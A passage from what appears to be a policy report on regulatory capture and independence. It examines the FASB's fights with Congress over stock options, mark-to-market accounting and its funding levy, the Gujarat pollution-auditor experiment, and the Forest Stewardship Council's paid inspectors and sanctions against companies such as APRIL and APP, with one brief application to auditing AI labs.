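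Listed companies must follow the FASB's standards because the SEC enforces them. The law gives the SEC the power to set accounting rules for these companies, and it has relied on the FASB to do so since 1973, according to *Financial Accounting Standards* (2004), testimony from GAO, the audit office of Congress. SEC chairman Arthur Levitt told Senator David Boren in a letter (SEC, 1994) that SEC staff read the comment letters on each proposal and attend the board's public meetings. By 2003 the SEC had formally overruled the board only once, in the 1970s, over how oil and gas companies should account for exploration. But Congress could pass a law taking away the board's authority, and companies that dislike a rule can ask it to.

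### What a stock option does to reported profit

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy the company's shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If the price rises from $30 to $50, the employee can buy at $30 and gain $20 a share. If it falls, the employee lets the option lapse. Young technology companies, which often have little cash, came to rely on options to pay staff.

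Under a 1972 rule, a company counted as a cost only the amount by which the share price on the day of the grant exceeded the option's fixed price. For most options that amount was zero. The alternative is to count the option's fair value, an estimate of what someone would pay for it that day. Fair value is almost always above zero, because the share price may rise and the holder doesn't have to pay until it does.

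*Accounting for Employee Stock Options* (Ruud 2004), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, illustrates the difference with an imaginary company that takes in $1,000 a year and owes its staff $1,000 for their work. In one version the company pays them entirely in cash, and in the other it pays $800 in cash and gives them options worth $200.

| | All cash | Options, 1972 rule | Options, fair value |
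|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cash pay | $1,000 | $800 | $800 |
| Cost of options | none | $0 | $200 |
| Reported profit | $0 | $200 | $0 |

The company does the same business and has the same staff costs in all three columns, but under the 1972 rule it reports a profit of $200, and no later entry in its accounts corrects the figure. The effect was large for some real companies. The network equipment maker Cisco reported earnings of $618 million for one quarter in 2002, and Ruud notes that counting its options at fair value would have reduced that figure to $250 million.

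### The retreat of 1994

The FASB took up accounting for employee stock options in 1984 and published a draft rule in June 1993. Companies would first disclose the fair value of the options in the notes to their accounts, and three years later they would have to deduct it from profit.

More than 500 letters had arrived in opposition before the draft came out, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*. A memo for a March 1994 rally in Silicon Valley told employees that "7 FASB Bureaucrats" threatened their stock options. The six largest accounting firms, whose clients would have to follow the rule, sent a joint letter of concern. Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill that would have blocked the rule and made the SEC redo the whole process of setting standards. Dennis Beresford, then the FASB's chairman, believed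 the bill would have put the board out of business.

Levitt at first defended the board. He wrote to Boren that Congress should not write accounting standards, least of all to serve the goals of one industry. On 3 May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a nonbinding resolution urging the board to keep the old treatment. It also resolved, almost unanimously, that Congress should respect the board's independence. Ten days later, Beresford (1994) thanked Senator Carl Levin for the second resolution and promised that the board would go on considering its proposal.

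Levitt then advised the board not to risk its future by requiring companies to deduct the cost. In December 1994 the board gave way. The final standard, issued in October 1995, required companies to disclose the fair value of their options in the notes but let them calculate profit without deducting it.

The board wrote in the standard that it still thought accounts would be more faithful if profit included the cost of options. It said it had chosen disclosure instead because it wanted to end a divisive argument, which had come to threaten the setting of accounting standards by a private body. Two of the seven members, John Foster and James Leisenring, voted against the standard because they thought neither the controversy nor the threat was a proper reason for that choice.

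The FASB published much of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss require for a finding of capture, and very few such bodies publish anything so candid. Its account of what investors needed supported one rule, but it adopted another under pressure from the companies that would have had to follow the first.

The companies did not need to use their funding as leverage to make the board retreat. Before 2002, accounting firms, their professional institute and about 1,000 companies voluntarily contributed roughly a third of the board's budget. They could have threatened to stop contributing, and a private threat might have left no record. But the recorded pressure came through the Senate and threatened the board's authority. *Stock Options* (Lyke and Shorter, 2005), a report for Congress, also attributes the retreat to the board's fear of losing its independence.

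Until 2002 only two major companies, Boeing and the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie, chose to deduct the fair value of options from profit. The new standard left everyone else's reported profit unchanged, but it put the undeducted amount in the notes, so investors could later work out what Cisco's earnings would have been with the deduction.

### Enron and the end of donations

Enron, an energy company, collapsed in late 2001 after disclosing heavy losses tied to partnerships it had kept off its books. According to the Congressional Record, Levin told the Senate in February 2002 that Enron had also deducted stock options as an expense on its tax returns but left that expense out of the profits it reported to shareholders. The FASB had agreed to let companies leave the expense out of reported profits.

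Levin also disclosed an email to colleagues from David Duncan, who led the accounting firm Andersen's audit of Enron, about a funding request. In February 2001 the International Accounting Standards Board, a private body in London that writes rules for use in many countries, had asked Enron for $100,000 a year for five years. Duncan wrote that Enron's chief accounting officer was inclined to pay and wanted to know "whether these types of commitments will add any formal or informal access" to the board's work. Duncan linked this interest to Enron's wish for more influence over rules in general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Plan Sought to Shift Blame*.

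Levin said Enron appeared to have pledged the money but never paid it. The international board had sent similar requests to other companies, and nothing in the report shows that it offered Enron anything in return. The email therefore shows what Enron hoped to buy, but not whether the board was selling access. The episode still illustrates the problem with donations, because the board had to ask for money from a company whose accounts its rules would govern. The FASB also relied partly on donations.

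The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 ended this for the FASB by replacing the contributions with the compulsory levy on listed companies, called an accounting support fee. A company now has to pay even if it dislikes the latest rule. Thomas's charge on computing power would similarly separate payment from approval. By 2003 Beresford thought the board had gained independence from business but might have lost some from politicians, because the SEC could now make trouble over the board's budget.

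### The same rule in 2004

The FASB reopened the question of options in March 2003 and published a new draft a year later. This time every company would have to deduct the fair value of its options from profit.

Richard Baker, a Republican congressman from Louisiana, sponsored a bill that would have limited the expensing requirement to options held by a company's chief executive and its four other highest-paid officers. It would also have required companies to value those options as if the share price would not fluctuate. An option to buy at today's price is valuable mainly because the price may rise, so this assumption would have made most of the options look worthless. Cliff Stearns, the Republican chairman of a House subcommittee on commerce, pointed this out at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *FASB Proposals on Stock Option Expensing* (2004). He also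 worried that the bill would forbid about 575 companies from continuing to deduct the full cost of their options.

The House passed an amended version of the bill on 20 July 2004, but the bill got no further. Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, opposed any attempt to block the rule, and the FASB issued it on 16 December. The SEC then gave many companies six more months to comply.

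The industry's arguments had hardly changed in ten years, but the board had more allies. The four largest accounting firms wrote to Congress to support the rule and the board's independence. *Big Four tells reps* contrasts this with 1994, when, by Cheney's account, the big firms did nothing. However, the SEC Historical Society's mention of a joint letter from those firms suggests that they did more harm than that. The SEC supported the board throughout. Scandals such as Enron had made it awkward for politicians to defend flattering accounts, and by July 2004 some 750 companies had adopted fair value or announced that they would.

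The levy was also new, and it may have helped, since companies could no longer punish the board by withholding money. But the scandals, the accounting firms' change of position and the SEC's support came in the same few years, so comparing 1994 with 2004 cannot separate the effects of these changes. The comparison does suggest that a standard setter needs powerful allies when the companies that fund it go to the legislature, even if its income is secure.

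### Three weeks in 2009

Five years later the board faced Congress again, with the levy in place. The dispute was over fair value, or mark-to-market, accounting, in this case the rule that banks and other companies report certain investments at the price they would fetch now. The rule covered many securities built from mortgages, but not ordinary loans that a bank meant to keep. During the financial crisis almost nobody was buying the securities, and the few sales were often by owners desperate for cash. Banks that reported large falls in value had less capital to set against their lending, and some had to raise more.

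The losses that banks had to report could look absurdly large. At a hearing on 12 March 2009, Paul Kanjorski, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on capital markets, described three mortgage securities at the Federal Home Loan Bank of Atlanta. The bank expected to lose $44,000 in payments on them, starting about 15 years later, but accounting rules required it to report a loss of $87.3 million.

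Robert Herz, then the FASB's chairman, first told the subcommittee that the board would probably publish new guidance for comment in early April. Kanjorski replied that three bills were pending and guaranteed that one of them would be law by then. Gary Ackerman, a Democrat from New York, asked whether the board could finish everything in three weeks. "We probably could", Herz answered, and after more questions he said it would. He later reminded members that he had "one vote of five" on what was then a five-member board. Tom Price, a Republican, asked whether the subcommittee should bring in the other four. The transcript is in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Mark-to-Market Accounting* (2009).

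On 17 March the FASB proposed two changes and allowed 15 days for comment. One gave companies more guidance on recognising an inactive market, so that they could estimate a security's value instead of using the price from a distress sale. The other concerned impairment, the point at which a company must treat a fall in value as lasting and deduct it from profit. Under it, a bank that did not intend to sell a security, and would not have to, could deduct only the part of the fall that came from payments it no longer expected to receive. It would report the rest outside profit. On 2 April, three weeks after the hearing, the board adopted both changes, the one on impairment by three votes to two.

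Levitt, by then out of office, wrote in The Washington Post that the FASB had often allowed three months for comment on significant changes. He thought others might be able to defend the decision, but not how the board had reached it. He argued that the board, in trying to keep Congress off its territory, had "surrendered some of it".

*Levitt, Beresford on Congress, FASB and Fair Value* (2009), a blog post from Financial Executives International, an association of corporate finance officers, gives a different account of the timing. The SEC had recommended more guidance on both inactive markets and impairment in a study for Congress dated 30 December 2008. The FASB's own panel of valuation experts had also asked for guidance on inactive markets, and the board had put the work on its agenda on 18 February 2009. The board had already issued guidance on inactive markets in October 2008, after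 a comment period of only six days. On this view, Congress mainly made the board finish sooner, at least on inactive markets. The post makes this case less firmly for impairment.

Finance officers have an interest in that reading, but the dates support much of it. They also show that the levy did not protect the board. Members of Congress had heard complaints from bankers, and the American Bankers Association and other lenders' groups put statements in the hearing record. A credible threat to write the rule into law was enough, as it had been in 1994, and nobody had to mention the board's budget.

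### The fight over the levy itself

In 2025 the board's opponents did target its funding. They objected to a 2023 standard that requires companies to disclose more about the income taxes they pay. Companies must list each state or country that receives more than 5% of the total and explain in more detail why their tax rate differs from the statutory rate. Investors had asked for this to help them judge the risks in a company's tax planning. The National Association of Manufacturers said it would cause "substantial competitive harm", according to Lugo's *Accountants' New Warning*. Fifteen House Republicans had made a similar complaint in 2023, while the standard was still a draft.

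In July 2025 House Republicans added a clause to a spending bill that would have barred the SEC from reviewing and approving the FASB's annual budget unless the board withdrew the tax standard. Without that approval, the board would have had no clear way to collect its levy. Zorka Milin of the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for corporate transparency, told Lugo that attaching such conditions to spending bills was common but using one against a standard setter's funding was new.

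Reporters asked Richard Jones, the FASB's chairman, whether the board might withdraw the standard under serious pressure. He declined to speculate but said that companies would be following it in their accounts for that year, according to Accounting Today's *FASB updates accounting for purchased loans as it faces funding threat*. The spending law that President Trump signed in November 2025 left the clause out, and the standard stayed in place.

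The clause may have failed for reasons that had little to do with respect for the FASB. It was a small item in a large bill, and Milin saw no interest in it among senators. But it confirmed Beresford's fear that the levy had given Congress a way to threaten everyone's payments at once.

The levy then fell 11% for 2026, from $32.8 million to about $29.2 million, or a little over half of the FASB's $55.3 million budget, according to figures in CFO Dive. The foundation pays for the rest from publishing and investment income, and it had to find more there because the budget fell by only about 1%. It budgeted for three fewer permanent technical staff, added two fellows, and maintained that the money was enough.

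No one has shown that the cut was a punishment for the tax standard. Francine McKenna, who teaches at Montclair State University, did not expect the cut to affect the board's projects. But she predicted that favoured subjects such as cryptocurrency would move "lightning fast" while others would wait for years or never reach the agenda. If she is right, outsiders can influence the board more quietly through its choice of subjects than by fighting a finished rule.

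### Influence before a rule reaches a vote

Public fights are easy to study because both sides leave letters and speeches. Karthik Ramanna, an accounting scholar, has looked for less visible influence.

A 2008 study by Ramanna concerns goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a company beyond the value of its identifiable assets less its debts. If a buyer pays $1 billion for a company whose assets, less its debts, are worth $300 million, the goodwill is $700 million. In the 1990s many merging companies could avoid recording goodwill by "pooling", which meant adding their books together at the old values. In 1999 the FASB proposed to abolish pooling and make companies write off goodwill within 20 years, which in this example would reduce profit by at least $35 million a year. Companies growing through mergers protested, and members of Congress took up their case.

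The final rules of 2001 abolished pooling but dropped the yearly write-off. Under the new test, a company had to reduce its goodwill only when its own estimates showed that the value had fallen. Ramanna found that political donations linked the companies that had lobbied to keep pooling with the members of Congress who had pressed the FASB. Companies also tended to support the new test more when it gave them more discretion. Ramanna concluded that the board had offered the test as a concession in return for ending pooling.

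The evidence is circumstantial, because companies give to politicians for many reasons and the board had technical arguments for preferring a test of value to a fixed yearly charge. Still, it fits a pattern in which companies lose on the main question but win on a detail that matters nearly as much to their profits.

In a 2013 study, Ramanna and Abigail Allen considered a different possibility, that the people on the board matter more than the pressure on it. They compared the careers and political ties of FASB members and SEC commissioners with the standards the board proposed during their terms. They judged each proposal by whether the big audit firms, in their comment letters, thought it would make accounts more or less relevant to investors, and more or less reliable. Members who had worked in financial services were more likely to propose standards that auditors considered more relevant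 but less reliable, partly because these members favoured fair value.

The board has had few members, so one unusual person could distort the result. Allen and Ramanna repeated the analysis leaving out one person at a time, and the result held. It shows that a board's rules depend partly on where its members spent their careers, even when nobody is pressing them. It does not show that former financiers served their old employers, since banks were among the loudest opponents of fair value in 2009.

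Neither a levy nor a ban on outside jobs can prevent people from influencing the rules through appointments. Speaking to the Senate in March 2009, Barbara Roper of the Consumer Federation of America asked Congress to require that investor representatives hold a majority on both the FASB and its board of trustees. FEI reports that she thought the board's independence had proved "more theoretical than real".

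### Whether economic harm justified the retreats

The FASB's official position has been that changing a rule because it would damage the economy is not its job, although doing so may be part of a standard setter's job. Beresford told Levin in 1994 that the board had neither the mandate nor the competence to judge the wider effects of a standard, and that favouring one industry would mean withholding information from investors. Herz took the same view at the 2009 hearing, according to IAS Plus' *FASB chairman's comments on mark-to-market* (2009).

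A serious objection to this position is that accounting rules change how companies pay people and how much banks can lend, yet nobody elected the board. A witness told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in 2004 that the treatment of options was "far too important" for an accounting board in Connecticut to decide alone. Lyke and Shorter note that some might also argue that standard setters have often taken economic consequences into account. If so, a board that listens to warnings of harm is not necessarily captured, and the question becomes whether the warnings were accurate.

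Opponents of the stock option rule were mostly wrong. They had predicted that it would cut reported earnings by up to half and scare investors away from young companies. The consulting firm Towers Perrin followed 335 companies that chose to start deducting the cost of options in 2003, and compared their share prices with those of about 900 large and medium-sized companies for 150 trading days before and after the announcement. It found no real difference. Ruud warns that companies with little to lose may have been the first to switch, but also gives a reason to expect the same result elsewhere, since investors could already find the figures in the notes to the financial statements.

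Companies did grant fewer options. In a July 2005 Deloitte survey, 75% of senior executives said they were cutting the number or had already done so, and ordinary employees lost the most. Opponents had predicted this too. But a company that stops granting options once it has to count their cost was probably granting some of them because they looked free. The cuts were therefore a poor reason to keep the cost hidden, even though they hurt employees.

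The better defence of the 1994 retreat is that it saved the board. If the FASB had insisted on the rule, Congress might have passed Lieberman's bill, and a weaker or more political body might have taken over. The board survived and issued the rule ten years later, though no one can test what would have happened had it not retreated. Levitt, who had advised the retreat, came to regret it and feared that he had encouraged Congress to interfere again.

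The warnings in 2009 had more substance. Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve chairman, was among those concerned that the rules could worsen a downturn, because falling prices reduced banks' capital and banks that sold assets to restore it pushed prices down further. Beresford, by then retired from the FASB, defended the guidance on inactive markets as a major improvement. He believed that some board members thought they had already asked for the same thing in October, but that companies had been afraid to use their judgement in case auditors or the SEC challenged them.

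Even so, Congress had another remedy, because bank regulators decide how much capital a bank must hold. Kevin Bailey, an official at the agency that oversees national banks, told the subcommittee that regulators already had the discretion to disregard some temporary losses. They could have eased the pressure on banks while investors still saw the full fall in value. William Isaac, a former head of the agency that insures bank deposits, thought this would do little good, because investors and depositors react to the published accounts. Isaac may have been right about the panic, but his argument implies that investors should see a smaller loss because the true one would frighten them. This reasoning is harder to defend for the impairment rule, which changed what counted as profit, than for the guidance on inactive markets, which could make the estimates more accurate.

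## Do inspectors report against the firms that pay them? The Forest Stewardship Council

The companies that fund the FASB fought over what its standards required. At the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), companies have only a third of the votes on the rules, but each one chooses and pays the inspector who decides whether it has followed them. So the FSC's label on wood and paper products is only as reliable as those inspectors.

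### Balanced rules, paid inspectors

The FSC's name came out of a 1990 meeting in California between timber users and traders and environmental and human rights groups, according to Designing Buildings' *Forest Stewardship Council*. The FSC held its founding assembly in Toronto in 1993, registered in Mexico the next year and moved to Bonn in 2003.

The General Assembly, the highest body of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), has more than 1,200 members in over 90 countries, according to the FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Each member joins an environmental, social or economic chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between richer countries (the "North") and poorer ones (the "South"). Within each of these six groups, organisations cast 90% of the votes and individuals 10%, according to the FSC's US office. Timber companies cannot raise their share by recruiting more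 companies, because the economic chamber's share of the votes is fixed.

They can still stop a rule they dislike. A motion passes only if all three chambers agree, according to *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* by Earthsight, a British group that investigates environmental crime. Earthsight accuses the timber industry of organising to veto the most important changes. At the October 2025 assembly in Panama, members voted on 36 motions and passed 16. The FSC does not say which chambers defeated the other 20.

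Earthsight's main example is a change that did pass, at the 2022 assembly in Bali. Until then, the FSC normally refused to certify plantations on land that companies had cleared of natural forest after November 1994. The new policy moved the cut-off to the end of 2020 and let companies that had cleared forest before then seek certification if they made amends. Pulp and paper companies benefited greatly. But under the voting rules as Earthsight describes them, the environmental and social chambers must also have accepted the change, so industry votes alone cannot explain it.

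Once members have agreed on a standard, private certifiers apply it and issue two main kinds of certificate. A forest management certificate covers how an owner runs a forest. A chain of custody certificate covers a company that handles the wood afterwards, such as a sawmill or a printer, so that certified wood doesn't get mixed with other wood. At the end of 2025 there were 1,678 forest management certificates and 68,037 chain of custody certificates. A forest management certificate lasts five years, with a yearly check.

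A separate company, Assurance Services International (ASI), accredits the certifiers and reviews their work. The FSC owns ASI outright, according to the FSC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). The FSC therefore controls both the standard and the accreditor, while the inspected company chooses its certifier.

The FSC charges each certifier an annual fee, which the certifier recovers from its clients. For chain of custody certificates, the fee depends on how much those clients earn from forest products (FSC's *Annual Administration Fee Update for Chain of Custody Certification* explains the calculation). When FSC (2025) announced a 5.7% rise from January 2026, it asked certifiers to adjust their prices accordingly.

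In 2024 this fee brought in $69.9 million of the FSC group's $81.0 million revenue, or 86%, while membership fees brought in $0.3 million. The FSC therefore loses almost nothing when a company gives up its membership in protest, but when it expels a large certified company it loses the fee on that company's sales. It still has a reason to expel the worst offenders, because it depends on shoppers trusting the label. It can afford to do so, since it held $60 million in cash at the end of 2024, enough to cover about ten months of spending.

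### What inspectors do when the client pays

A certifier can favour a client without taking a bribe. It can spend fewer days in the forest, give a manager the benefit of the doubt, or class a breach as minor, which lets the company keep its certificate and correct the breach later. Each decision may look reasonable. Certifiers also know that a company that dislikes their decisions can hire another certifier.

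It is hard to tell how much this biases their reports, because outsiders usually see only the report. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) solved this problem for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat by sending a second inspector to take the same measurements.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the factory hires and pays. To keep auditors honest, the state's pollution control board recertified audit teams every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. An auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification. Yet many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on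 average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit cost about 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study.

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them under the existing system and changed the arrangements for the other 233, chosen by lot:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
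- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the rechecks.

Towards the end, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the factories that still chose their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of the factories between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the colleges found 19% in that range. A reading just under the limit would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes.

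False passes fell by about 80% under the new arrangements. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 in the second year), and the same firm was more likely to report a violation at a factory assigned to it at random than at one that had hired it. Much of the difference therefore comes from how auditors got their work and were paid, not from a few unusually honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the 233 factories were also polluting less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

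Because the researchers changed everything at once, they could not separate the effects. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not vary it at random. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

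Gujarat's auditors were accredited throughout, and some still filed false reports. Accreditation alone may therefore not be enough for SAFA, whose planned work includes deciding who may audit an AI lab, or for the GNI, whose accredited assessors also negotiate their fees with the company they assess. Anthropic has suggested assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund, which is close to what worked in the experiment.

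The Gujarat result is less certain to hold for forest certification, for two reasons. First, the law forced the Gujarat factories to buy audits, and many wanted only cheap paperwork. A timber company volunteers for the FSC, often because a customer cares about the label, and it may lose that customer if journalists find illegal logging behind it. Second, although a certifier could lose its accreditation, as a Gujarat auditor could, campaigners watch certifiers much more closely.

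Forest inspections are also harder to check than pollution readings. Two technicians who sample the same chimney ten days apart can expect similar numbers, but two honest inspectors may disagree about whether a village freely consented to logging. That would make it hard to pay forest inspectors by accuracy. Random assignment and pooled payment would not need such precise measurements. The FSC already calculates a charge from companies' sales, so it has some of what it would need to run a common pool. It would still need enough inspectors to assign, and in 2025 it was running a recruitment campaign to help certifiers find more.

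### What certification changes in the forest

Nobody has repeated the Gujarat experiment with forest inspectors, but researchers have compared certified forests with similar uncertified ones. These studies test the standard and its inspectors together, so a difference between the forests would be evidence that certifiers don't pass everyone.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Central Africa, where logging roads let hunters into remote forest. Certified companies must close old roads, forbid the transport of wild meat, give workers other sources of meat and send out patrols. In *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024) looked for the effects of these measures with 474 automatic cameras in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. They paired each of seven certified concessions with the nearest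 uncertified one that had similar terrain and forest, and ran the cameras in both at the same time.

Researchers used nearly 1.3 million photographs of 55 species to calculate how often an animal passed a camera. Mammals appeared 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions. The gap was much larger for big animals, which hunters prefer and which breed slowly.

| Animals | How many times as often they appeared in certified concessions |
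|---|---|
| Over 100 kg | 2.7 |
| 30–100 kg | 2.5 |
| 10–30 kg | 3.5 |
| Under 10 kg | No difference |
| Forest elephants | 2.5 |

Field teams also found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps in the certified concessions. This is consistent with certification reducing hunting, but the teams differed between sites and may not have searched equally well.

The sample is small, and for all mammals together the result only just passes the usual test of significance (*p* = 0.041). Zwerts and colleagues had no measurements from before certification. They carefully matched the sites on elevation and distance to roads, rivers, villages and protected areas, but they could not match the companies. A firm that already controlled hunting would find it easier to get a certificate, and its animals would have been there without one. The study included every company certified in the region at the time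 except one, which refused access. If that company refused because it had something to hide, leaving it out would make certification look more effective than it was.

Earlier work in Indonesia dealt better with the problem of who chooses to certify. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) used data on villages in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, from 2000 to 2008. It compared changes around certified concessions with changes around similar uncertified ones, so that any lasting difference between the two groups would cancel out. The results were still mixed. Certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and the incidence of air pollution by 31%, but it had no clear effect on fires and increased the area of small gaps inside the forest by about four square kilometres on average.

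In *Does Eco-Certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) also matched certified forests with similar uncertified ones, this time in Mexico, and followed both over time. They detected no effect on deforestation, but a small effect could have been lost in the year-to-year variation.

These results differ partly because of which forests get certified. If the best-run forests are certified first, as one would expect when owners pay for the inspection, the certificate may only confirm what they were already doing. A study that compares them with average forests will then overstate the FSC's effect, while one that follows the same forests over time will find little change. Where careless firms join because a buyer insists on the label, certification has more to correct.

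The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Companies that log selectively take only a few trees per hectare, so satellite images may show little deforestation whether or not the company has a certificate. Cameras on the ground can detect hunting that the images miss. A Peruvian study, which Zwerts and colleagues discuss, found no effect of certification on the number of bird species, but birds move easily between forests, and a count of species does not show whether any of them have become rarer.

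The newest study has the broadest scope but offers the least evidence about inspectors. Inoussa Boubacar and Yaya Sissoko used data on 70 countries from 2000 to 2021 and found that certification helps to maintain or increase forest cover, most strongly in lower-middle-income countries. The FSC's annual report presents this as confirmation that its system works, without giving the size of the effect. It is hard to establish cause from country-level figures, because a government that improves its forestry laws may both attract certifiers and slow deforestation. National forest cover also includes much land that no certifier has visited.

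Together, the studies make it unlikely that certification is worthless everywhere, but they do not show how often a certifier passes a forest that should fail. A system could improve forests on average and still certify some serious offenders.

### How the FSC cuts ties with a company

A certifier can withdraw a certificate from a particular forest or factory. The FSC's board can go further and end every contract with a company and its whole corporate group. The FSC calls this disassociation and has described it as its most severe sanction. Its Policy for Association sets the rules, which cover conduct such as illegal logging, large-scale forest clearance and human rights abuses, even in forests that the FSC never certified. Without such a policy, a company could get the label for its best forest while destroying another.

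Four cases show how the board has used it.

| Company | What prompted the case | Ties cut | Position since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Pulp and Paper (APP) | Destructive forestry | October 2007 | Agreement on a path back, May 2024 |
| Danzer | Complaint by Greenpeace International, November 2011 | May 2013 | Returned August 2014 |
| APRIL | Complaints by campaign groups about deforestation and human rights | August 2013 | Agreement on a path back, November 2023; suspended since September 2025 |
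| Schweighofer | Complaint by WWF, November 2015 | 2017 | Returned November 2021 |

Danzer, a large maker of wood veneer, was the quickest to return. Greenpeace complained about the company on 7 November 2011, according to Nelson and Kipalu (2014) of the Forest Peoples Programme. The FSC says a complaints panel found the group indirectly responsible for human rights violations through SIFORCO, its logging subsidiary in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Danzer had sold SIFORCO by the time the board acted, but the sanction covered the whole group, so another subsidiary, IFO, lost its certificates in the neighbouring Republic of Congo.

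The FSC then agreed conditions with Danzer and commissioned the Forest Peoples Programme, which campaigns for the rights of forest communities, to check whether the company had met them. The reviewers recommended readmission only if Danzer accepted further measures, and the company returned in August 2014 (WBPI, *FSC reassociates with Danzer Group*, 2014). According to the FSC, John Nelson, who led the review, said the changes at IFO set "a new benchmark" for certified loggers in the Congo Basin. The sanction changed what Danzer did, and the group that checked the result had little reason to flatter either side.

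The board was more hesitant with Holzindustrie Schweighofer, an Austrian company that was one of Europe's largest timber processors. The conservation organisation WWF had complained in November 2015 about the company's timber from Romania (WWF, 2017). The FSC's expert panel spent almost a year on the case and concluded that Schweighofer had encouraged illegal sourcing. When the FSC published the panel's report in December 2016, it put the company on probation and let it keep its certification. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that had done its own investigation of the company, condemned the decision in *Stolen Wood, Certified* (2016).

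WWF pressed the FSC to look further into the legality of the wood and into false measurement of deliveries. New allegations then emerged, and the board cut ties with the company in 2017. The probation fits the pattern in Carpenter and Moss's test, in which a body knows of a violation, has the power to act and holds back. But the probation lasted only months, and the FSC had paid for and published the evidence against a large company in its own system.

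Schweighofer, which renamed itself HS Timber Group, had to meet conditions that outside stakeholders helped to write. The company returned in November 2021 after what FSC (2021) described as a four-year programme. FSC's *Holzindustrie Schweighofer* records that two independent reviews had found that it met the conditions.

APP and APRIL, two Indonesian pulp and paper groups, stayed out far longer. APP took nearly 17 years to reach an agreement with the FSC, and APRIL took ten. Expulsion puts little pressure on a company that has enough customers who don't want the label. APRIL said in 2013 that it had left of its own accord, according to Eco-Business' *Paper giant APRIL hires former FSC chief Kim Carstensen, eyes recertification*.

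### The path back for APP and APRIL

Both companies now follow the FSC's Remedy Framework, a procedure for repairing past harm to forests and communities. An assessor establishes what damage the company did. The company then agrees remedies with the people affected and carries them out, while a third-party verifier checks each stage. The company can apply for certification only after the verifier confirms the work. By October 2025, APRIL (2025) had identified almost 700,000 hectares for possible restoration and 263 villages that might be owed redress.

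In July 2025 the FSC received reports that Toba Pulp Lestari, a company in APRIL's group, had taken part in violence against an Indigenous community in North Sumatra. On 25 September the FSC suspended APRIL's process and demanded an independent investigation and a plan to prevent such violence from happening again, according to its *Asia Pacific Resources International Holdings Ltd. Group (APRIL)*. APRIL (2025) replied that campaigners were treating the framework as a punishment, and warned that the campaigners' demands would make it too complex to carry out.

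APRIL met the FSC's conditions on 3 June 2026, but the suspension stayed in place because the company had announced a few days earlier that it would buy wood from suppliers reported to have cleared forest after 2020. It had also relaxed the cut-off date for its suppliers from 2015 to the end of 2020. The FSC uses the later date itself, so the change would not by itself break its rule. But FSC (2026) said that the stricter date had been an important reason for talking to APRIL, and that buying from firms such as PT Mayawana Persada raised doubts about whether the company could enforce any date. Environmental groups asked the FSC to end the process altogether (Jong 2026, *Pulp and paper giant APRIL's supplier choices*).

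The FSC's fee income rises with certified sales, so it has a financial reason to welcome APRIL back. It kept the suspension even after the company had met the first set of conditions, which is good evidence that the board can resist a large potential payer, at least when campaigners are watching.

APRIL has also sought influence more quietly, by hiring Kim Carstensen, who led the FSC for more than 12 years and praised the company's first steps towards remedy while in office. Carstensen remains an individual member of the FSC and can vote on motions and in board elections. That vote matters little, because individual members together hold only a tenth of the votes in each group. Carstensen's knowledge of the FSC's staff and procedures may be more useful to APRIL. When Eco-Business asked about a conflict of interest, the FSC said it could not disclose what members did in meetings.

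With APP, the problem concerned a company that was already certified. In January 2025 the FSC suspended APP's process after learning that APP and Domtar, a North American paper maker, had come under the same sole owner. Paper Money's *FSC Extends Suspension on Asia Pulp & Paper Agreement Until June* (2025) reported that the FSC hired a law firm to study the links between the two groups, then had to replace it because it had a conflict of interest involving Domtar.

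If the FSC decided that Domtar belonged to APP's group, it might have to expel a large certified company. The FSC later let APP's remedy process resume, which campaigners called premature and contrary to the FSC's own policies, according to Eco-Business' *Forest Stewardship Council lifts suspension of Asia Pulp & Paper harms remedy*. When the FSC published *Stakeholders call for scaled up and accelerated remedy*, APP was still at the first stage, assessing the damage, and the FSC had commissioned a review of what the connection to APP meant for Domtar.

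### Who finds the violations

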